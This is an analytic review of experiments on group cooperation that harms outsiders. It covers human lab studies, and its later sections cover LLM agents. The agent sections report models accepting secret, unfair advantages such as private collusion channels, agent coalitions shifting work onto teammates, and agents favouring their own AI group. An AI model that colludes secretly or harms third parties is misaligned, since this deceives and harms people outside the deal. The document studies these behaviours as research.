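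Recipients followed the message 90 per cent of the time, whichever option it proposed. If senders also kept to their own messages, about nine in ten pairs coordinated, compared with about half of pairs choosing independently. By this estimate, messages raised an insider's average earnings from 3 to 5.4 units and lowered the outsider's from −0.5 to −0.9. With messages, insiders agreed on harming the outsider about as often as on sparing them.

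When deciding alone, nearly half of Bradley's students spared the outsider a loss of 10 units, compared with 20 per cent of Bland and Nikiforakis's students, who could spare the outsider a loss of 12. Bradley notes that the university was very small and that many subjects knew each other, so an anonymous outsider may still have been a friend.

### How deserving are the outsiders?

Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1991), in *Egoism, Parochialism, and Universalism*, argue that cooperation in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma can come from universalism, the norm that people should restrain their selfish impulses to benefit humanity, or from parochialism, the norm that they owe cooperation to their own "solidarity group".

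The subjects followed neither norm consistently. Groups whose members interacted spared outsiders they thought deserved their help, a pattern that Schwartz-Shea and Simmons call "discriminating universalism". They conclude that general moral appeals and material incentives for individuals won't make such groups less parochial, and that any remedy has to address how worthy the particular outsiders seem.

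If they are right, insiders do not give all outsiders the same weight B. A welfarist cares equally about a cent lost by a popular outsider and one lost by an unpopular outsider, so restraint towards one well-liked outsider is weak evidence of impartiality. The students in Johnsen and Kvaløy's experiment, for example, might have cooperated more readily in the first match if the money had been going to an organisation they disliked.

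### Bosses, consensus and averages

In *Organisational structure, communication and group ethics*, Ellman and Pezanis-Christou (2007) studied firms that could earn more by harming an outsider. Two insiders ran each firm and always split its profits equally. They chose a plan from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more spending to reduce the harm. The table gives the payoffs in euros for some of the plans.

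| Plan | Each insider | Outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | −6.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 5.20 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

This is a variant of the dictator game, not a social dilemma, because the insiders' earnings never conflict. Selfish and coalitional players both want plan 0. A welfarist with both weights at 0.8 only slightly prefers plan 6, because each step up to that plan costs the two insiders 50 cents each and gives the outsider €1.20, a net gain worth 6 cents to this player.

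In half the firms, one insider was the boss and chose the plan. The other could only accept it or quit, and quitting left all three people with nothing. In the other half, the two insiders made simultaneous proposals until they agreed, and got nothing if they hadn't agreed after ten minutes. Half the firms of each kind also allowed written messages. The subjects were 192 students in Strasbourg, with 16 groups of three in each of the four treatments.

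Without messages, firms with a boss treated the outsider no better than firms run by consensus. Messages made firms with a boss significantly kinder to the outsider, and less likely to harm the outsider than consensus firms that also had messages.

Ellman and Pezanis-Christou explain this by who feels responsible. A subordinate with no say may see the harm as the boss's doing. Being able to object makes the subordinate feel involved, while the boss remains clearly in charge. In a consensus firm, each insider can leave some of the responsibility to the other. The proposals fit this account, because the more generous insider gave way faster than the less generous one, as if letting the partner take the blame. This difference disappeared when insiders could talk, but the researchers think talk between equals also strengthens their loyalty to each other at the outsider's expense.

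Some suggestive evidence comes from outside the laboratory. A 2003 study by Askildsen, Jirjahn and Smith found that German firms whose workers had a legal right to take part in management polluted less than comparable firms.

The published article, *Organizational Structure, Communication, and Group Ethics* (Ellman and Pezanis-Christou, 2010), adds firms that implemented the average of the two insiders' proposals. These firms treated the outsider better than firms that decided by consensus and firms with a boss whose subordinate did not feel responsible.

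Averaging by itself should not help the outsider. Suppose one insider wants plan 0 and the other wants plan 6. If both propose what they want, the average is 3, which is also the average result if a coin toss decides who is boss. The improvement must therefore come from a change in what insiders propose. They may feel more responsible when their own proposal always counts, but they may also exaggerate. If the averaging firms used the same scale, an insider who wants plan 6 and expects the partner to propose 0 could propose 10 and get plan 5, at which the outsider loses nothing. The selfish partner can't exaggerate in the other direction, because the scale stops at 0.

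Applying these results to a cartel or a public good would be risky. When insiders make a binding decision together, nobody can free-ride, so the outsider loses the protection that free-riding gave. In Delaney and Jacobson's game, for example, a selfish boss who set one contribution for all four insiders would choose the maximum, because each of them would then earn 2 cents for every token they gave up. A procedure that makes people feel responsible could still leave the outsiders worse off.

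### A vote before the roles are drawn

Engel and Rockenbach tested a decision procedure in a true social dilemma. After the first ten rounds of their public goods game, all seven members of each group voted on whether to recommend a contribution of 0, 10 or 20 points. The recommendation was not binding, so the dilemma remained. Nobody knew when voting whether they would be an insider or an outsider in the next ten rounds, because the computer redrew the roles after the vote.

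When contributions harmed outsiders, only one of nine groups recommended 20 points, compared with six of nine when outsiders were unaffected and six of nine when they benefited. After the vote, insiders in the harmful version contributed 2.7 points less on average, down from about 7 points to about 4.5. As a result, each outsider lost about 2.2 points less per round, and each insider earned about 1.6 points less. The fall in contributions was highly significant in Engel and Rockenbach's regression, but only borderline significant when they compared the nine groups before and after the vote (p = 0.05).

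Voting did not generally lead insiders to contribute less. Contributions rose by 3.1 points when outsiders were unaffected. Contributions hardly changed when they helped outsiders, which Engel and Rockenbach attribute to insiders' dislike of earning less than the outsiders.

Insiders in the harmful version may have felt obliged to respect the wishes of people who might have ended up as outsiders. But people could have voted for zero contributions without any concern for others. A voter had a 4 in 7 chance of becoming an insider. If everyone contributed 20 points, insiders would earn 32 each and outsiders 4, so the voter could expect 20 on average. If nobody contributed, the voter would get 20 for certain, so anyone who disliked risk would vote for zero. People who had been outsiders in the first ten rounds were also more likely to vote for zero than those who had been insiders.

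Following a low recommendation also doesn't require a sense of obligation. Engel and Rockenbach call it a sacrifice, and it does lower the insiders' earnings as a group, but each insider still earns more by contributing less. Conditional cooperators may have contributed little simply because a low recommendation led them to expect little from the others. Groups that had voted for 10 points provide better evidence that insiders took the recommendations seriously. Their average contributions came close to 10, even though a selfish insider would have contributed nothing.

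Restarting after a break can also change behaviour. In a control treatment with unaffected outsiders and no vote, contributions were half a point higher in the second ten rounds than in the first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The restart therefore seems unlikely to explain a fall of 2.7 points, but Engel and Rockenbach did not run this control with harmed outsiders.

The experiment also can't show whether giving outsiders a vote mattered. All seven players voted before learning their roles, so insiders might have shown the same restraint if only four had voted.

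Blanco and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Hauser and others in which each group could use up a resource or leave some for the next group. When individuals decided for themselves, a minority took so much that the resource ran out, but when the group voted on how much to take, enough remained for the next group, which had no vote. Voting can protect outsiders in this way if most insiders want restraint and the result binds everyone. In a cartel, where most members may want high prices, a binding vote could instead harm outsiders.

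## Who harms another group when there is another way to cooperate?

When cooperation harmed outsiders in these experiments, insiders usually had no other way to help each other. We therefore can't tell from an insider's choice to cooperate whether they disliked the outsiders, were indifferent to them, or regretted the harm but cared more about fellow insiders.

If a third option lets players help their group without hurting anyone, those who only want to help the group have no need to do harm. If it lets them help everybody, a welfarist no longer has to choose between doing harm and doing nothing.

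Psychologists have built several games in which players can cooperate either with or without harming another group. Members of that group make the same choices at the same time, so they are not passive outsiders.

### One's own group or both groups

*Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups* (Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues, 2018) used a nested social dilemma, in which two groups of four make up a collective of eight. Each player had ten units to keep, give to a pool for the player's own group, or give to a pool for both groups. Giving to the own-group pool had no effect on the other group in one version of the game, but cost its members money in the other. The table shows what one unit was worth to each person.

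| Use of one unit | The giver | Each other member of own group | Each member of other group | All eight together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +€1.00 | 0 | 0 | €1 |
| Own-group pool, harmless version | +€0.50 | +€0.50 | 0 | €2 |
| Own-group pool, harmful version | +€0.50 | +€0.50 | −€0.25 | €1 |
| Pool for both groups | +€0.25 | +€0.25 | +€0.25 | €2 |

A is again the weight a player puts on a fellow group member's money, and B is the weight on the other group's money. Compared with keeping a unit, giving it to the player's own group pool is worth −50 + 150A cents in the harmless version and −50 + 150A − 100B cents in the harmful one. Giving it to both groups is worth −75 + 75A + 100B cents.

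A coalitional player with A = 0.8 and B = 0 values the own-group pool at +70 cents whether or not it harms the other group. A welfarist with A = B = 0.8 values it at +70 cents when it is harmless but −10 cents when it is harmful. The welfarist values the pool for both groups at +65 cents, so they should switch to it when the own-group pool is harmful.

The players were mostly students at the University of Amsterdam. A computer assigned them to "Team Triangle" or "Team Square". Before the game, they chose nine times between three ways of dividing imaginary points with a stranger. One choice was between 500 points each, 560 for the player and 300 for the stranger, or 500 for the player and 100 for the stranger. These choices measured their social value orientation, which Haucap and colleagues had also tested. Players who chose the equal split at least six times counted as prosocials. Those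 who maximised their own points at least six times, or their lead over the stranger at least six times, counted as proselves.

The first experiment had 101 players and the second had 174, excluding players who fitted neither category. The table gives approximate contributions to the own-group pool, calculated from the reported averages and confidence intervals.

| Units out of 10 given to own group | Harmless version | Harmful version |
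|---|---|---|
| Prosocials, first experiment | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Proselves, first experiment | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Prosocials, second experiment | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Proselves, second experiment | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Prosocials gave significantly less when giving harmed the other group (p = 0.001 and p = 0.002), while proselves gave about the same whether or not it did. Proselves were mostly individualists, who had taken as much as they could for themselves in the points test, yet in this game they gave about three units to help their team. They behaved more like players with a weak preference for helping their own team than like selfish players.

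Aaldering and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that prosocials are "unwilling to impose harm on the out-group". A prosocial who gave 2.7 units to the harmful pool took nearly 70 cents from each of the four people in the other group, and in the second experiment prosocials did as much harm as proselves.

It is also uncertain what prosocials did with the money they held back. In the first experiment, average giving to both groups rose from 1.44 units in the harmless version to 2.57 in the harmful one, roughly as we would expect if welfarists switched pools. In the second, it hardly changed (1.92 and 1.97 units), and players kept more for themselves in the harmful version (5.30 units instead of 4.52). These averages include proselves, but they give little support to the claim that prosocials generally respond to harm by helping everyone instead.

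### A harmless pool beside a harmful one

In the third experiment, 169 players could each keep their €10, give to both groups, or give to either of two pools that helped their own group, one of which also harmed the other group. Helping one's own group cost the same through either pool. On average, players kept €4.04, gave €2.94 to the harmless pool and €2.11 to both groups, and put only €0.91 into the harmful pool.

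This time social value orientation was measured as a continuous score, from a test in which people used sliders to divide money. The more prosocial half gave €3.35 to the harmless pool and €0.76 to the harmful one, and the less prosocial half gave €2.52 and €1.06. So even the less prosocial people mostly avoided doing harm when that cost their group nothing. This suggests that the proselves in the first two experiments harmed the other team because they were unwilling to help their own team less for its sake, not because they were hostile to it.

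Aaldering and colleagues excluded one player as an outlier for putting the whole €10 into the harmful pool. Including that player did not change their results, but it seems odd to remove the clearest example of the behaviour the harmful pool was meant to detect. The paper also gives the harm as 25 cents per euro in the payoff table but 50 cents in the description of the procedure.

In all three experiments, about two thirds of players gave more to their own group's pool than to the pool that benefited both groups. The researchers see this as a preference for helping one's own group, but players may have done it partly because it cost them less. The researchers write that the two pools cost the giver the same, but each unit given cost 50 cents in the own-group pool and 75 cents in the pool for both groups. In the harmless version both pools produced €2, so even a welfarist would choose the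 own-group pool unless they valued other people's money as much as their own.

The third experiment partly addressed this problem. For some players, each euro given to both groups returned 40 cents to each of the eight people instead of 25. At the lower return, a player with A = 0.8 should prefer this pool to the harmless own-group pool only if B is above 0.85, which means caring more about the other group than about one's own. At the higher return, B only needs to be above about 0.21.

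Players gave an average of €1.68 to the pool for both groups at the lower return and €2.56 at the higher one. Given the reported spread, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance if the two halves were about equal in size. At the higher return, the pool for both groups received almost as much as the €2.68 given to the harmless own-group pool. Aaldering and colleagues stress that giving to the harmless own-group pool did not fall significantly at the higher return, and infer that prosocials who used it were not just trying to maximise everyone's earnings. Some players probably favoured their own group, but many seem to have been willing to help both when the return was high enough.

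### Three theories of parochial cooperation

Aaldering and colleagues asked whether parochial cooperation, meaning making a personal sacrifice to benefit only one's own group, depends on a wish to do better than other groups. They tested predictions from three theories.

In Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis's version of group selection theory, cooperation evolved through violent conflict between groups in human prehistory. Groups whose members made sacrifices for each other and attacked their rivals were more likely to survive, so the two tendencies evolved together. From this, Aaldering and colleagues inferred that people would give more to their group when doing so also hurts a rival, whatever their social value orientation.

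Henri Tajfel and John Turner's social identity theory leads to the same main prediction for a different reason. It holds that people draw self-esteem from their group's standing relative to other groups, so they should value a larger lead. Each unit given puts every member of one's own group 50 cents further ahead of the other group in the harmless version and 75 cents further ahead in the harmful version, at no extra cost. The effect should be strongest among people who identify with their group, and earlier studies had found that prosocials identify more strongly than proselves.

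The third theory, bounded generalised reciprocity, comes from Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues. In this theory, people help members of their group because they expect help from the group in return, and they have no particular wish to harm anyone else. People should therefore give more when they expect more from fellow members, and whether giving hurts another group should make little difference.

The main prediction of the first two theories failed in every experiment. In the first two experiments, players overall gave about a quarter less to their own group in the harmful version than in the harmless one. In the third, 71 per cent of players gave more to the harmless pool than to the harmful one, and 8 per cent did the opposite. Prosocials held back most from the harmful version, although social identity theory, as the researchers read it, predicts that they would favour it most.

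Identification with the group was unrelated to giving in the first experiment. In the second, people who identified more with their group gave more to it. In the third, they gave more to the harmless pool but not to the harmful one. This fits the idea that people who feel attached to a group help it more, but not the idea that they want others to lose.

The results fit bounded generalised reciprocity better, because players who expected their team to give to a pool gave more to it themselves in all three experiments. But the theory did not predict that people would give less when giving harmed the other group. Aaldering and colleagues added that prediction for prosocials, based on earlier evidence that prosocials dislike hurting people. The players' expectations are also weak support for the theory, since players in the first experiment stated them after choosing and may have assumed that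 others were like themselves. The results are clearer evidence against a general wish to beat the other group than for any one theory.

Students placed at random in Team Triangle have no history with Team Square, so a theory about prehistoric warfare could still be right even though they avoided harming Team Square. Real rival groups provide a harder test of the theory.

### Bornstein's game and the harmless alternative

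In Gary Bornstein's intergroup prisoner's dilemma, players can keep their money or give it to a pool that pays their own group and takes money from another. Suppose there are two groups of three, and each player starts with 100 units. Each unit given pays every member of the giver's group half a unit and costs every member of the other group half a unit. If all six players give everything, each receives 150 units from their own group's giving, loses 150 to the other group's, and ends with nothing. If they had all kept their money, each would still have 100.

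Players in this game cannot help their own group without harming the other, so considerate people can look aggressive. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, had 193 fans of two rival German football clubs, Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, play it in groups of three. They first measured how willing each fan was to give up money for a fellow supporter, then how each fan divided money between a fellow supporter and a rival when they could keep none of it themselves. The first test measures A, and the second shows how B compares with A.

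Fans who cared more about fellow supporters gave more to the pool that hurt the rivals, and so did fans who favoured their own side more strongly in the second test. Each measure predicted harmful giving even after controlling for the other. A high contribution in Bornstein's game can therefore come from generosity towards one's own group, hostility towards the other, or both.

In 2008, Nir Halevy, Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv added the option of giving to a pool that paid a player's own group just as much without affecting the other group. With the payoffs above, giving 100 units to this harmless pool is worth −50 + 100A to a player, and giving them to the harmful pool is worth −50 + 100A − 150B. The two differ only by 150B, so anyone with a positive B should choose the harmless pool, however small B is. A player with B = 0 has no reason to prefer either pool, and only a player with a negative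 B gains from choosing the harmful one.

Most people in experiments with this game help their own group without harming the other. In *Personality Correlates of Out-Group Harm* (Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues, 2024), 693 people in the United States played in arbitrary groups. On average, they kept 47 per cent of their money, gave 43 per cent to the harmless pool and put 10 per cent into the harmful one. Columbus and colleagues add that in earlier studies only a minority did harm, even when the groups were enemies or had fought in the past. These studies include the experiments with football fans and party supporters in Weisel and Böhm's *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (2015).

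The harmless pool in Halevy's game lets people help their own group without harming the other, so avoiding harm requires almost no concern for the other group. In the experiments with passive outsiders, participants had to choose between helping their group and sparing the outsiders. The low rate of harm in Halevy's game therefore doesn't show that people rarely harm others for their group's sake.

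### Four options

Halevy's game still doesn't separate players who want to help only their own group from those who want to help both groups equally. The latter have no way to do so, and may give to the harmless own-group pool as the nearest substitute. The original nested dilemma includes a pool for both groups but no harmful one, so players who would like to hurt the other group can only withhold help from it.

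Aaldering and Böhm (2020), in *Parochial Versus Universal Cooperation*, presented a game that combines all the options. Its payoffs match those in the table for the higher-return version of the 2018 experiment. The next table shows what giving up a unit is worth to each type of player, when keeping it would be worth €1. It includes a hostile player, who values a euro for a fellow group member at 80 cents and would pay 20 cents to make someone in the other group lose a euro.

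| Player | Pool for both groups | Harmless own-group pool | Harmful own-group pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (A = 0, B = 0) | −60 cents | −50 | −50 |
| Coalitional (A = 0.8, B = 0) | +36 | +70 | +70 |
| Welfarist (A = 0.8, B = 0.8) | +164 | +70 | −10 |
| Hostile (A = 0.8, B = −0.2) | +4 | +70 | +90 |

Each type except the coalitional player has a single best choice. A selfish player keeps the money, a welfarist gives to both groups and a hostile player chooses the harmful pool. But the test for impartiality is lenient. Even a player with A = 0.8 and B = 0.3 would give to both groups, because the pool that benefits both produces much more in total.

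In two online experiments, Aaldering and Böhm divided American players into Democrats and Republicans. In a third, they divided students by whether they had over- or underestimated the number of objects on a screen. The table compares these three samples with the Amsterdam students who played for the same returns. The figures for partisans are midpoints of the reported confidence intervals.

| Units out of 10 | Kept | Both groups | Own group, harmless | Own group, harmful |
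|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2018 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Students, 2020 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Partisans, first experiment | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Partisans, second experiment | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The two student samples divided their money almost identically. Partisans put more into the harmful pool, but they also kept less and gave slightly more to both groups. The difference may therefore reflect who takes part in online studies as much as political hostility.

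The first online experiment shows that leaving out an option can distort the results. A separate set of partisans played Halevy's game, which has no pool for both groups, and gave 4.24 units to the harmless pool for their own group. Players in the four-option game gave a total of 5.83 units to the two harmless pools. Aaldering and Böhm suggest that people who wanted to help everyone had kept some of their money when they could help only their own group. An experimenter who used only Halevy's game would have mistaken some of these people for selfish and others for parochial.

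People can also give to a pool just because it is available. A player who spreads money over every pool will put some into the harmful one without wanting to hurt anyone. Aaldering and Böhm doubt that this affected their comparisons, because the number of options did not significantly change giving to the pools that appeared in both games. But it could still explain some of the roughly one-tenth of the money that went into the harmful pool.

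### Do prosocial people do less harm?

Who does harm depends on the other options. Among the football fans, who could only keep their money or use it against the rivals, those who cared more about their own side did more harm. When the Amsterdam students could help both groups instead, prosocials gave less to their own group if doing so harmed the other. In Aaldering and Böhm's four-option game, more prosocial students gave more to both groups (r = 0.22) and kept less. Social value orientation was almost unrelated to giving to the own-group pools, whether harmless (r = 0.07) or harmful (r = −0.07).

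The usual test of social value orientation also doesn't separate concern for fellow members from concern for rivals. It measures concern for an anonymous stranger who is neither, so two people with the same score can have very different values of B. Measures of empathy don't separate the two either. Aaldering and Böhm expected empathic students to give more to both groups, but these students gave more only to the harmless pool for their own group.

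Columbus and colleagues looked for traits that predict harm when a harmless alternative exists. The best predictor was the "Dark Factor" of personality, a readiness to pursue one's own ends at other people's expense and to justify doing so. People who scored one standard deviation higher put about 4 more units out of 100 into the harmful pool in a sample of 891 Democrats, and about 2 more in the sample with arbitrary groups. High scorers gave less to the harmless pool but did not keep significantly more for themselves, which looks more like spite than selfishness. The trait explained only 1 to 3 per cent of the variation in harm.

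### When the other group can strike back

Players may choose the harmful pool out of spite, but the other group usually has one too, so they may also choose it out of fear or in retaliation for an attack they expect.

Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023), in *Parochial reciprocity*, tested this with 973 Democrats who played Halevy's game against Republicans. The Democrats knew that chance would decide whether any harm the Republicans intended took effect, and each made a separate decision for each outcome. They put 22.5 out of 100 units into the harmful pool if the harm took effect and 16.6 if it did not.

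Democrats who expected more harm from the Republicans also did more harm, but only when the Republicans' choices could hurt them. Players with low concern for Republicans did more harm too, whereas concern for fellow Democrats did not predict harm. How much harm players expected fellow Democrats to do mattered most. Those who expected little put about 12.5 units into the harmful pool, and those who expected a lot put in about 26.6. They may have wanted to match their partners, as conditional cooperators do, or assumed that others would act as they did.

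Even the 16.6 units do not measure how people treat a passive victim, because the Republicans had still chosen whether to try to hurt the other group. In a 2016 experiment by Robert Böhm, Hannes Rusch and Özgür Gürerk, the other group had no decision to make, and harm to it disappeared, according to Columbus and colleagues. *Social motives in intergroup conflict* (Weisel and Zultan, 2016) likewise found that people's behaviour depended on whether the other group's actions harmed them, not on whether their own actions affected the other group.

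A group that can act can help insiders as well as threaten them. In the Amsterdam experiments, players who expected the other group to give to the common pool gave more to it themselves, and some may have done so to return the favour. Passive outsiders can do neither, so insiders might treat them better or worse than players treated the other group in these games.

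## What do existing games show about AI agents that gain at others' expense?

Researchers have also run social dilemmas with LLM agents, which are large language models given a role, information and a set of possible actions. Most of these studies treat cooperation as success. None of the studies discussed here includes an outsider who receives a payoff but cannot act. Some let agents gain at other players' expense, which is the closest thing we have to evidence about how agents would treat an outsider.

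### Tests that count only the players' payoffs

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play four dilemmas against one another, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. It scaled the results so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The average in single-round games was 0.07. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 nearly always defected.

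Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in ways that should make cooperation pay.

| Change to the rules | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| New partner each round, who comes with a record of past play, including that of earlier partners | 0.23 |
| New partner each round, who comes with a record of their own past rounds only | 0.32 |
| Same partner for several rounds | 0.59 |
| Players can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 0.70 |
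| Players can sign contracts to pay each other depending on what they do | 0.80 |

These scores count only the players' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each, so cooperation gains the pair 2 points. If it also took 3 points from a bystander, it would do more harm than good, but the score would be the same. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that contracts, mediators and long enough repetition can sustain any outcome that all the players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. The proof sets no condition on what happens to anyone else, so a contract that gets two firms to share the cost of a bridge could also get them to fix prices. The researchers warn that cooperation may be undesirable between "agents that disregard other agents' utilities", and give collusion as an example.

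The scores are also weak evidence of what the agents care about, because the researchers told each one to maximise its own points. Agents that defected in a single round and agents that cooperated under a contract were both following that instruction.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, did not set the agents' goals. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent first chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without this option. It then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's fund, which grew by 60 per cent before the group shared it equally.

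Agents based on four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. Those based on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. All of these models are now old, and Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defect in single-round games even without reasoning, though this may be because the models were told to maximise points.

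Here too, nobody outside the game could lose anything. The most generous model, Llama-3.3-70B, put about 131 tokens per round into the funds across its seven agents, for a combined gain of about 79. If each contributed token had taken one token from a bystander, the bystander would have lost about 131, and the top-ranked model would have done the most harm.

### Cooperation without concern for the partner

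Agents may also cooperate because they expect their partner to think as they do. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told agents in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma how similar their partner was to them, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of nine models never cooperated at 0 per cent and always cooperated once similarity reached somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini always defected, GPT-4o chose roughly at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent but never at 100 per cent.

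If a partner copies an agent's choice with probability s and otherwise defects, as many of the models assumed, then under CoopEval's payoffs cooperating earns 2s points on average and defecting earns 1. Cooperating therefore earns more if s is above 50 per cent. The agents' written reasoning followed this logic, mostly referring to their own earnings and rarely to the welfare of both players.

A selfish agent can cooperate even in a single round if it believes its partner will mirror its choice. Cooperation at an outsider's expense would then be weak evidence of loyalty to the partner, as it is with people in repeated games.

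Mirroring also changes how much harm an agent should expect its own choice to cause. Under the "at least one" rule, cooperating adds no harm if the partner will cooperate anyway. But an agent that is sure its partner will copy it is choosing between two cooperators and none, so cooperating adds the full harm whether the rule requires one cooperator or two.

This could matter in practice because many agents run on the same few models. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise.

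### When is a joint gain collusion?

In 2023, Jack Foxabbott and colleagues proposed a definition of collusion based on payoffs, which Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, restate and apply. It compares the agents' behaviour with a baseline, such as how they behave when they have no means of coordinating. The behaviour is weakly collusive if it meets two conditions:

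- there are at least two colluders, and each of them earns more on average than in the baseline;
- there is at least one victim, who is not a colluder, and every victim earns less on average than in the baseline.

It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both the baseline and the new behaviour are equilibria.

In Haucap and colleagues' price-setting game, when both players set the high price, each earns €4 more than if both set the low price, while the outsider loses €3. This is weak collusion relative to joint low prices, but not strong collusion, because either player could earn another €2 by undercutting the other. For players who care only about money, cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is never strong collusion, but in a repeated game it can be, because the threat of retaliation may make cooperation an equilibrium.

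The definition doesn't depend on intention or secrecy. Two firms that openly develop a better product and take customers from a third are weakly collusive, while agents that plan to cheat someone and fail are not. It also doesn't depend on whether the colluders gain more than the victims lose. High prices in Haucap and colleagues' game count as collusion even though they raise total earnings by €5.

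### Offers of an unfair advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether agents would accept an advantage that they could share with one ally over the other players. The advantage was a private message channel in some cases and exclusive strategic hints in others, and each was described as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent could refuse without penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the advantage took effect only if the partner accepted too.

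Ten of twelve models accepted both offers at least 98 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but they often accepted when a neutral description said the advantage was private and exclusive without calling it unfair. Zeng and Rudzicz later tested four newer models and got similar results.

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
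|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A refusal did not always mean that a model objected to unfairness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused tools that Zeng and Rudzicz made available to every player on equal terms, while Qwen2.5-72B always accepted them. Accepting a neutral offer does not prove indifference to others either, because the agent had to work out for itself that other players might lose.

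Some agents were mainly following their instructions to win. Without an explicit instruction to maximise points and survival, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14 per cent of the time instead of always, though it still accepted every offer of the channel. All eight models with publicly available weights accepted as often as before. Mentioning ethical concerns had a stronger effect, reducing acceptance among the larger models to between 0 and 16 per cent.

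A partner's refusal could also protect the other players. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints that the researchers called unfair, but the partner it nearly always chose was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused, so only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance.

To find out who lost, Zeng and Rudzicz had four small models play two games with and without these advantages. In Liar's Bar, players place cards face down and claim they match a target card. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge risks elimination. Allies with a private channel mostly agreed not to challenge each other. They averaged 31.8 points per game, compared with 10.3 without the channel, while the other two players' average fell from 3.9 to 3.1.

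Although this meets the definition of weak collusion, total points rose because the allies gained far more than the others lost. A welfarist who only added up points would approve of the alliance. But Liar's Bar is a contest, and if players care about their rank, the alliance harmed the others by more than their small loss of points.

The second game, Cleanup, contains a public goods problem. Players score by collecting apples. The apples stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river, but cleaning earns no points. A player can also freeze a neighbour for five steps. After two players formed an alliance, the other players' scores largely stopped rising. An equality index, where 1 means everyone earns the same, ended at 0.94 without an alliance and 0.67 when allies had a private channel.

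The victims in both games were rivals who could fight back, so agents may harm a bystander more or less readily than they harmed these rivals.

### Coalitions inside cooperative teams

Agents in a team have less reason to treat each other as opponents. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents shared tasks such as scheduling meetings, allocating software work and transferring hospital patients. They told every agent to help the team, then gave two of them a private channel.

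The researchers measured each agent's regret, meaning how much more reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the average regret of its teammates minus its own. This advantage rose in 11 of 19 models compared with teams that had only a public channel. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own combined reward, the advantage rose in 15 of 19.

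The first result is weak evidence that agents collude without being told to. If the channel made no difference and each model was equally likely to show a rise or a fall, at least 11 of 19 would show a rise about one time in three. At least 15 would show a rise only about one time in a hundred, but in that condition the agents were following the researchers' instructions.

The agents' messages do not suggest much hostility either. A separate model rated how collusive each conversation was, from 0 to 5. Without the instruction to favour the pair, the rating rose by a point or more in only 2 of 19 models. In one such conversation, an agent proposed that the two avoid duplicating each other's work so they could cover more ground, which should help the whole team. With the instruction, an agent suggested steering the heavy work towards the others. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they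 can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another channel.

A rise in the pair's advantage also does not prove that anyone lost, since the pair may have done better while its teammates did as well as before. In the hospital task, the harm to the team depended on who was in the coalition. When a coalition told to favour itself included the agent in charge of shared resources, it usually came out ahead, while the team did about as well as it did without a coalition. Coalitions of ordinary departments with the same instruction were less successful and often reduced the team's performance.

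Nakamura and colleagues define collusion mainly by how far a coalition's choices reduce the team's total reward. Under this definition, a coalition that sabotages the team at its own expense is colluding, but one that moves rewards from teammates to itself without lowering the total is not. Under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, the second coalition is colluding and the first is not. Even when the definitions agree, they may miss harm outside the team. The total in these tasks is the sum of the agents' own rewards, so a loss to anyone else counts only if it lowers an agent's reward.

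### How much does a group's gain cost others?

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied how much the other group lost when agents favoured their own. They assigned 64 agents based on GPT-4o mini to two arbitrary groups. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two other players, and its own choice earned it nothing.

When both recipients belonged to the same group, agents on average chose close to the middle option, which gave both the same amount. When only one recipient belonged to the agent's own group, agents favoured their own group if the other group also consisted of AI agents, but not if the researchers said its members were human.

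Wang and colleagues report the chosen option's average position on the list. The table compares the option nearest that average with the equal split.

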